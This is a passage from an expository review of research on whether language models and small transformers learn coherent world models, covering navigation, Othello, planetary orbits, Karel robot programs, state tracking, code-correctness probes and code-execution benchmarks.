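Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the city that each network's routes implied, to make the errors visible. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its real position and follows the directions in 6,400 generated routes. It uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue correctly for longest. It also limits how long streets can be and how many can leave an intersection.

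The map for the random-walk network contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To test whether random errors could explain these flaws, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, so the network's errors were not just random.

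The algorithm that draws the picture assumes that all the routes are based on one fixed map. The network might instead produce its turns by rules that don't correspond to any map. In that case, the picture shows that the routes are inconsistent with one another, but not that the network contains a distorted street plan.

### Detours

The inconsistencies would matter little if the networks could still find their way. Vafa and colleagues therefore introduced detours. At each step of a route there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination. This is the share of routes that remained valid:

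| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.69 suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this network fail. The shortest-path training routes have about 38 directions on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly two-thirds of routes that long would have no detour, which is close to the network's score of 0.69.

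The random-walk network did far better, although it was no better on ordinary routes. It had more data than the other two, but the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The network for routes with traffic was the same size (1.5 billion weights) and processed more tokens in total, going through 1.7 billion five times, while the random-walk network went through 4.7 billion once. The more likely reason is that random walks show what happens after all sorts of turns, including bad ones, while shortest routes rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

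More training on the random walks helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same data six times because performance had not levelled off after one pass. They also trained networks with extra tasks, such as predicting several tokens ahead and, in the method they proposed, predicting the network's next hidden state from the current one and the next token.

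| Training task | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next hidden state | 0.71 | 95% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.50 and 74%, because the networks and test details differ. Within the table, though, training networks to predict several tokens ahead improved their handling of detours but not their compression scores. Another variant of multi-token training scored only 0.32 on compression but 87% on detours, slightly better than ordinary training. A low compression score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a network will handle changed conditions.

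Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it steps that don't exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two routes, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. Zhong and colleagues trained a very simple model to predict both one and two steps ahead. Because C and D both lead to E, the training also strengthened a direct step from A to D, which is in neither route. The model had learned that both routes end at E but had mixed up the steps that lead there. Zhong and colleagues add penalties that tie each prediction to the hidden states that actually follow, and report better compression and more robustness on the Manhattan data as well.

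### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two copies of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on random and championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 1% detours | Valid games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

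The copy trained on random games comes very close to recovering the world of Othello. This is strong evidence, independent of probes, that it learned a coherent model, and it shows that next-token prediction can produce one.

The championship copy's zero is harder to interpret. The tests compare the moves a model allows with the legal moves, but championship records show only the moves experts chose. Experts avoid many legal moves, and the order of earlier moves may hint at who is playing and how. A good predictor of expert play could therefore allow different moves after two sequences that lead to the same board. A similar explanation applies to the shortest-path networks, because their training penalised them for giving probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. But this explanation does not account for the detour results, in which the championship copy made illegal moves after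 an unusual move.

The researchers also gave seating puzzles to eight language models from 2024 or earlier. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information for a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression. The paper's text puts every model at or below 0.40, but its table lists 0.53 for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5.

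This test was strict too. For each state, the researchers tried the same five further statements after two equivalent descriptions, and the model failed if its judgments of any statement differed. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 37% of the time. The low scores could therefore come from fairly ordinary mistakes in reasoning, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

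### Planets without gravity

Finite automata are a poor fit for physics, where positions vary continuously. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to test whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. The method is called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read hidden states. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's laws should easily learn a new quantity that depends on masses, positions and velocities, but struggle to learn one that doesn't.

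Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' coordinates. It predicted one step ahead very accurately, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planets stayed still. The researchers then made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the true physical state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network generalised by physical state, each copy should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

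In a more concrete test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. A search program then looked for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)). When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered the right law all five times.

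The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The planet's coordinates therefore contain almost no evidence about its mass, which the formula includes. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect how they move. The formula was again wrong, so the missing evidence can't explain the whole failure.

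The way the network received the coordinates may be a better explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network starts with unrelated lists of numbers for neighbouring intervals and has to learn from the data that they are close together. They found that a linear probe of the trained network's token representations recovered the coordinates only roughly, accounting for 86% of their variation. Without precise positions for the planets, a network can't calculate the distance that the force depends on.

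Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers. To stop its small errors from building up over a long forecast, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training. What the network learned depended on how much of the past it could use:

| Positions available to the network | How well a linear probe recovers the force | How well it recovers the shape of the ellipse |
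|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given 100 positions, the network appears to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. It appears to compute the force instead, as in Newton's method, when given only two positions, because they cover too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse. Fitting an ellipse also produced better long forecasts, so prediction alone did not favor Newton's method.

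This is good evidence that the original failure came partly from the tokens, but it is weaker evidence of a Newtonian model. All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position, and the network never had to learn how mass affects it. Each component of the force is also roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe might therefore find the force in a network that only stores its inputs and predicts the next position well. Liu and colleagues did not edit the network's activations to rule this out. They also chose the limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more.

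Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's coordinates and ten force values, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so they evidently did not connect the numbers with it. A model can therefore know a law from text without recognising where it applies, though a test on five solar systems can't show how general this gap is.

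### One model or many local rules

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also trained new networks on 20 million Othello games, then tested how the networks learned arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to reproduce the board, its answer often had some discs wrong but enough right to give the correct set of legal moves. In the five-corner town, the equivalent mistake would be to treat corners 2, 3 and 4 as the same corner, because E and W are possible from all three.

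Earlier training on Othello nevertheless helped a great deal with some new tasks. A network that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy at saying which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started with random weights. Legal moves alone don't determine the disc count, so the network must have carried over other information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 post on Othello-GPT's internals, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, as evidence that the network uses many separate rules of thumb instead of a coherent world model. They also cite similar work on arithmetic. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The two descriptions are compatible, because separate rules of thumb could carry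 out either step.

Local rules are not necessarily a defect. For example, after the opening "C5 C6", one local rule is enough to identify Black's legal move at D6: if D6 is empty, D5 is "yours" and D4 is "mine", then D6 is legal. Othello has 960 such patterns, one for each combination of playable tile, direction and number of trapped discs. A network that applied all 960 to an accurate board would never make a mistake about legality. A programmer would write a short loop that covers every case, but nobody could distinguish the loop from the complete list by testing outputs.

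A list of separate rules behaves differently from a loop when the list is incomplete. A loop that handles two trapped discs also handles six, but a network with separate rules has to learn the rule for six from games in which that rare pattern occurs. Cao and colleagues found that illegal moves gain probability late in the game. Missing or imprecise rules might be why, though nobody has shown this. A network could also learn `fetch` as separate rules, with one for a limit of three attempts and another for four. It would then give correct waiting times for common limits but could fail at a limit of 23.

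A large enough set of local rules can be a coherent model, because coherence requires only the right behaviour across situations. The Othello model trained on random games passes the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly, whatever mechanism it uses. However, local rules may not guarantee the right behaviour in situations that were rare or absent in training.

### People's maps, and worlds without a state list

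People's mental maps are inconsistent too. Many Americans are surprised to learn that Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, even though San Diego is on the California coast. They still have a model of their country, so it is fair to object to requiring a perfect score as evidence of a world model. The objection is weaker for the networks that failed after one detour, because people with bad mental maps usually find another way. But the comparison is not quite equal, because a driver can read street signs and notice a wrong turn, while the networks had only their list of directions.

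A more serious limit, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that most worlds are not finite automata with known rules. `fetch` would fit that description because it makes at most three attempts, but a program that can count without limit has infinitely many states. The researchers suspect that the ideas of compression and distinction extend to richer worlds, but they leave this to future work.

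The compression test is also hard to apply to ordinary text, because how a text continues depends on its form as well as on the situation it describes. A story and its French translation describe the same events, but a good predictor should continue one in English and the other in French, which the test would count as a failure. Similarly, the lines `x = 3` and `x = 2; x = x + 1` leave a program in the same state, but programmers who write one may format the next line differently from programmers who write the other. A fair test of coherence for code therefore has to compare what a model predicts the programs will do, not what text it predicts will come next. This is possible for execution, because a computer can supply the correct state after every line, but no one has a comparable list of the states and rules that govern why programmers write what they write.

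## Program states inside models trained on code

Researchers can compare a network's hidden states with what a program really did at each step, much as they compared Othello-GPT's with the board.

### Exact and approximate execution

Execution semantics gives every command a rule that turns one state into the next. If $s_{i-1}$ is the state before the command $c_i$, then

$$s_i = \operatorname{exec}(c_i, s_{i-1}).$$

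Applying the rules in order, starting from an input $s_0$, produces the program trace for that input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces.

Often a rough description of the state is enough. *Abstract interpretation*, a technique from the 1970s, replaces each state with a coarser description and runs the program on the descriptions. Suppose we know only that the whole number `x` is negative:

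| Line | Exact value if `x` is −3 | Sign for any negative `x` |
|---|---|---|
| `y = x * x` | 9 | positive |
| `z = y + 1` | 10 | positive |
| `w = x + y` | 6 | unknown |

The last column covers every negative number in a single run, but its result is sometimes inconclusive. For example, `w` is 6 when `x` is −3, but 0 when `x` is −1. The results of a sound abstract interpretation may be inconclusive but are never wrong.

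### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) looked for an abstract interpretation inside a network. It used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The paper's version has an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square.

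The abstract state consists of the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faces an obstacle. Suppose the robot starts facing north, and the only obstacle nearby is two squares to its east:

| Command | Direction | Position | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | north | start | no |
| `turnRight` | east | start | no |
| `move` | east | 1 east | yes |
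| `putMarker` | east | 1 east | yes |
| `turnLeft` | north | 1 east | no |

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text gave the five input grids with their outputs, square by square, followed by the program. No text showed a grid from the middle of a run. They trained a 350-million-weight network from scratch to predict the next token. It had no special mechanism for interpreting the examples, though Bender and Koller had thought a learner would need one.

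In each test, Jin and Rinard gave the network five new pairs of input and output grids and let it write a program. The program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into the right outputs, even if it differed from the original program that had produced them. The finished network succeeded on 92.4% of 10,000 tests.

The model improved in three phases. During the first half of training, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, its programs were very repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every test with nine `pickMarker` commands. In the third quarter, its programs became much more varied, but the share that were correct rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same while the share of correct programs rose above 90%.

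This last rise doesn't seem to come from better imitation of the training programs, because the network's predictions of those programs improved no faster in the last quarter than before. The programs it wrote also became shorter, on average, than the ones it trained on, even as more of them worked.

### Reading the robot's state

As the network wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states, averaged them across layers, and trained three probes to predict the robot's abstract state. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its accuracy on direction, position and obstacles. At the end of the network's training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, the probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and the probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%.

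These averages hide large differences. Here is the largest probe's accuracy on each feature, by how many commands the robot had carried out:

| Commands so far | Direction | Position | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 93.3% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 74.9% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 87.6% | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 62.9% | 80.2% |

Every training program had at least six commands, so the network had never received the result of running only one to five and can't have been recalling those states. There are signs of some recall at six commands, where the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumps from 51.5% to 59.9%. The position scores fall steadily, as they would if errors built up during execution. But a robot's position is also easier to guess early on, because after one command it has moved at most one square.

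Jin and Rinard also report that the probes' scores rose together with the share of correct programs over the second half of training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two measures that improve with training will tend to be correlated.

### Does the network or the probe run the program?

The hidden states might contain only the input grids and a list of the commands written so far. A probe trained on the correct states could then learn the rules of Karel and run the program itself. As with Othello, random labels wouldn't test for this.

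Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands mean:

| Command in the program | Milder change | Harsher change |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `putMarker` | add a marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | remove a marker | turn right |

They kept the network and its hidden states unchanged, reran the programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the robot's new states. With the real meanings, the four-command program above leaves the robot one square east of its start, facing north. The milder change leaves it one square west of its start, still facing north, and the harsher change leaves it one square north, facing west. If the hidden states hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn either set of new rules as easily as the real ones, but if they hold the robot's real state,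 the new states should be harder to predict.

| Probe | Real meanings | Milder change | Harsher change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The middle probe lost a substantial 12.4 points under the harsher change, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because only two of the five real commands turn the robot, while four do after the change. A probe working from only a list of the commands would have more turns to add up, and might do worse for that reason alone. However, the gap was close to zero in the middle phase of training and grew as the network learned to write correct programs. A fixed difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain that growth, although for the largest probe the link between the gap and the share of correct programs was not statistically significant.

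The milder change only mirrors the robot's path, so the difficulty stays about equal. For the same reason, a capable probe that finds the real state can often convert it into the mirrored one. The largest probe lost only 1.7 points, as one would expect whether the network tracks the robot or merely lists the commands. The linear probe's loss of 5.9 points under the milder change may be the most informative result, since a linear probe can do very little converting or executing of its own.

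In a further test, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and had the network read an existing program. The network couldn't determine the next command here, so the fairest target for the probes is the state after the previous one. There, the milder change lowered the three probes' scores by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 points, while the harsher change still lowered them by between 4.8 and 15.1. Nothing like this had appeared in training, so poor results were likely. Still, the gap from the milder change nearly disappeared, which suggests that the output grids contributed a good deal to the original result. A network given the robot's starting and final positions can work out much of the route without executing the commands one by one.

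### States that haven't happened yet

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one and two commands later, before the network had written those commands. They interpret success at this as a sign that the network encodes what it is about to write. For comparison, they calculated how often one would be right by knowing the current state perfectly and assuming that it won't change:

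| Source of the prediction | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assuming no change | 100.0% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

No probe beats the simple baseline at one step ahead, and only the largest probe beats it at two steps, by 1.7 points. The probes are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have to read the current state from the network, which they do imperfectly. Their scores also fall more slowly than the baseline's as they predict further ahead, so the hidden states probably contain some information about later states. That information need not be a plan, because when a program is nearly finished, the state two steps ahead is the final one, which the output grid in the prompt already shows.

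These results are reasonable evidence that the network encodes the program's state, but not that it uses that state, because Jin and Rinard didn't edit the network's activations. The programs are also far simpler than real code. They have no loops or branches, so each command runs exactly once, in the order written. The training text included inputs and outputs, so the experiment can't show what a network would learn from source code alone, which is the case Bender and Koller's Java argument is about.

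### How many steps fit into one pass

A loop can run thousands of times, which raises a problem that ten-command programs avoid. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it computes each token in a fixed number of rounds. If each step of a program needed its own layer, no model could follow a program that runs for more steps than the model has layers.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer simulating a finite automaton, such as the three-corner town described earlier, often doesn't have to apply the commands one at a time. It can combine them before applying them to any state. Each command is a function from old states to new ones, and applying two functions in a row is equivalent to applying a single function. One layer can therefore combine neighbouring commands in pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and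 so on. Ten such layers cover 1,024 commands, and twenty cover about a million.

Shuffling objects is a good example. Write 42315 for the shuffle that sends the first object to position 4, the second to position 2, the third to position 3, the fourth to position 1 and the fifth to position 5. Follow it with 12534 and then with 21345:

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
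| 42315 | D B C A E |
| 12534 | D B A E C |
| 21345 | B D A E C |

The first two shuffles combined are equivalent to 32514, which takes A B C D E to D B A E C. One can also combine the last two first. The shuffle 12534 followed by 21345 is equivalent to 21534, which takes D B C A E to B D A E C again. Combining shuffles doesn't require knowing the arrangement, so different parts of a long sequence can be combined at the same time.

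Liu and colleagues proved that this method works for every finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For example, a network can track a light switch by counting all the presses at once and checking whether the total is odd. It can also track a robot in a corridor with two layers. Moves into a wall have no effect, so the network finds the last time the robot was at a wall and subtracts the leftward moves since then from the rightward ones.

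Liu and colleagues proved, however, that no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can track shuffles of five objects for sequences of every length, unless two classes of problem, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, are the same. Problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and use gates that can count. For problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The usual conjecture is that the two classes differ, but the question is open.

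Ordinary code contains such shuffles. The Python line `a, b = b, a` swaps the values of two variables, and a program made of swaps among five variables is exactly this problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by the kind of update they allow. In the easiest, a program sets each variable once and never changes it. In harder ones, the program can overwrite a variable with a stated value, and in harder ones still, variables can affect each other in limited ways. The hardest allow any update to a finite state.

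In the general construction behind the logarithmic result, the width of the network grows with the number of possible states, so the result doesn't prove that a network with a few dozen layers can run almost any program in one pass. A program with one 32-bit number in memory has about 4 billion states, and a program with two has the square of that. Real programs have regularities that a network could exploit, as it can with the corridor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a compact solution for each of them. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

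### What training finds

To see what networks learn in practice, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 commands from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 attempts was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Networks that had learned the light switch from sequences with about as many presses as non-presses also made more mistakes when the proportion changed. They seem to have counted the presses and learned which totals are odd, so they could get an unfamiliar total wrong.

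Liu and colleagues avoided these failures by training the network to write down each state before computing the next, and to attend mainly to recent text. The network then has to carry out only one step at a time, with a new pass through all its layers for each. On the light switch task, it stayed perfectly accurate at new lengths and proportions. The limits of fixed depth therefore don't apply in the same way to a model that writes out its working instead of answering at once.

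Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which method networks use to track shuffles. They trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 shuffles, giving them the correct arrangement after each shuffle. If a network applies one shuffle per layer, a probe should be able to read the arrangement after one more shuffle at each successive layer, whereas if it combines shuffles in pairs, the number of shuffles accounted for should roughly double from layer to layer. Li and colleagues also ran pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, and copied hidden states from one run into the other to find which positions still affected the answer at each layer.

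Both tests suggested that the networks used doubling, and none appeared to go through the shuffles one at a time. Some combined the shuffles directly, as in the worked example. Others first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then combined the shuffles to find which of the remaining arrangements was correct. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Networks that combined the shuffles directly usually handled longer sequences better, but both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly.

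This complicates the search for program states. Partway through a network that works by doubling, the hidden state at the fiftieth shuffle may encode the combined effect of the last eight shuffles on any arrangement, but not yet where the objects are. A probe for the current arrangement would fail there, even though the network is making progress toward the right answer. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

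### From readable to usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether full-size models can use the information a probe finds in them. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs, each with a one-digit answer, and had 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families give the answer immediately. At every layer, they applied two tests to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The first was a linear probe for the correct digit. For the second, they copied the hidden state into another run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer.

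In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model studied most closely, the probe could first decode the answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before both tests succeeded together. Across the other models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because both tests can't succeed together before the probe is first correct. A probe can also get the right digit by chance at an early layer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

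The activation edits are more convincing. Sometimes the correct answer became usable, but the model still gave a wrong one. When Chen and colleagues put the earlier hidden state back at a later layer in these cases, the model gave the right answer 47.8% of the time on average. The models had evidently reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers.

Chen and colleagues wrote matched pairs of programs in which one used a loop and the other spelled out the same updates line by line. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both, but it more often failed to become usable in the version without a loop. For 107 pairs in which each update changed two linked variables, they copied the output of two late layers' feed-forward parts (the parts that process each position separately) from the loop run into the other run. This closed 82.6% of the difference in how strongly the model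 favoured the right answer, but it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The model's different treatment of the two versions is a failure of coherence in the sense used above, since both pass through the same values.

Nested function calls were especially hard. When the depth of the calls increased from one to three, the model reached a usable answer and kept it on only 2.5% of programs, down from 61.1%. The probe could still decode the answer at about the same layer. The drop is consistent with the model running out of layers before it finished, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly. The models had to answer at once, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would do if they could write out each call.

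### Predicting whether code will work

Other probes predict whether a program is correct rather than what state it is in. Papers usually report their results as an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied such a probe before the model had written anything. He gave Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, 444 programming problems and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of the problems. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted which attempts would pass, with an AUC of 0.881. Harder problems tend to have longer prompts, and prompt length alone predicted success with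 an AUC of 0.657. After he removed the part of the hidden states that varied in proportion to prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842.

No program exists at that point, so the probe can't be reading the state of one. Most likely, the hidden state reflects how hard the problem is for this model, or how closely it resembles problems from training. Di Cicco controlled only for length. The collection labels its problems easy, medium or hard, so comparing the result with those labels would show how much of it comes from difficulty.

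The same explanation is relevant to a much larger study of coding agents, which are language models that work through a task by reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded hidden states from 22,714 attempts to repair or extend real software, with a median length of 52 steps. They trained linear probes to predict four facts about the current code: whether it parses, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer of them than at the start, and whether it has broken anything that used to work. The probes for passing all the tests reached an AUC of 0.83 with Qwen3.6-35B and 0.73 with Laguna-XS.2.

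Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50, so the result doesn't come from memorising labels. It also isn't confined to one set of tasks, because the correctness probes' scores fell by less than 0.1 when Silva and colleagues moved them between two benchmarks. But the shuffling test can't rule out that the probes detect task difficulty, because shuffling removes every link between hidden states and success, including that one. If a model's hidden states reflect how easy a task is before the model starts, a probe can predict success without any information about the code. The agent may also have just run some tests, in which case the results are already in the text.

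Silva and colleagues then had the probes predict whether the code would be correct many steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. They conclude that agents represent the outcome of edits they have yet to make. But they compared their probes with chance, which is much easier to beat than the baseline from the Karel experiment, the assumption that nothing will change. The agents made a median of only two edits per attempt, so the code 25 steps later is often the same, and a probe that detects whether the current code is correct will seem to predict whether the later code is. Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that agents use this information, which would require editing the activations.

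## How well models predict what a program will do

A model can give a wrong answer even when a probe finds the right one inside it, so researchers also judge models by their answers. They usually give the model a program and an input and ask for the output, which they can easily check by running the program. The score shows whether the model can use what it encodes, but not how it reached its answers.

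### Short functions

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, *CRUXEval*. They had a language model write about 102,000 Python functions, filtered out those that needed difficult arithmetic or a lot of memory, and drew 800 at random from the rest. The functions are 3 to 13 lines long, and a good programmer should be able to work out each one in about a minute. GPT-4, the best model at the time, predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

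This is one of the functions it got wrong:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

`rstrip("a")` removes any "a"s from the end of a string. The input was "xxxxaaee", which ends in "e", so the program's first line does nothing and its second removes the two "e"s, leaving "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx". Yet when Gu and colleagues asked for an input that would produce "xxxxaa", GPT-4 gave a correct one.

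Being good at writing code didn't guarantee a good score on CRUXEval. WizardCoder is a version of Code Llama trained further on model-written examples. It solved 73.2% of the problems in a standard test of code writing, compared with 53.7% for the original, but did no better than the original on CRUXEval.

CRUXEval is now too easy to separate the best models. In September 2025 an open model from Meta with 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) scored 94.3%. High scores may also overstate how well models can predict what a program will do. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) changed the inputs, and separately rewrote the programs without changing what they do. Most models' scores fell slightly, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. A coherent model of Python should handle a rewritten program as well as the original. GPT-5.2's score may have fallen because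 its training data included the original problems, which have been public since January 2024. Models also did worse when a changed input made the program stop with an error.

Later tests cover more than a program's output. In REval, a model must also predict which lines run, what value a variable holds after a given line, and which line runs next. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), REval also penalises a model that gets a later question right after getting an earlier one wrong, since the right answer may be a lucky guess.

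### Longer runs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test, made from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Each of its 400 cases has four questions. Two ask for the program's output, one on an input that gives a shorter run and one on an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables when the longer run is stopped inside a loop or just after it. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. In the table, a missing reply counts as wrong.

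| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
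| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning has the largest effect, adding between 33 and 55 percentage points to the same model's overall score. Longer runs are also harder. Across 2,397 pairs of answers about the same Python program, models got only the shorter run right in 528 pairs and only the longer run right in 147. Chen and colleagues note that a longer run may also involve larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the only cause. Questions about variables require every value to be right, so a model that independently got each of three values right 87% of the time would get all three right only 66% of the time.

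A model doesn't always have to follow a long run step by step. One of the programs goes through a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. The short input, 00110, takes five steps and gives 9. The long input repeats "01" 501 times and takes 1,002 steps. On that input, the program adds *t* − 1 to the total at each odd-numbered step *t* and 2 at each even-numbered step, so the result is

$$(0 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 1000) + 501 \times 2 = 251{,}502.$$

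A model that recognized this pattern could answer without executing the loop. That would arguably require a better understanding of the program than tracing it, but the method works only if the input is regular enough.

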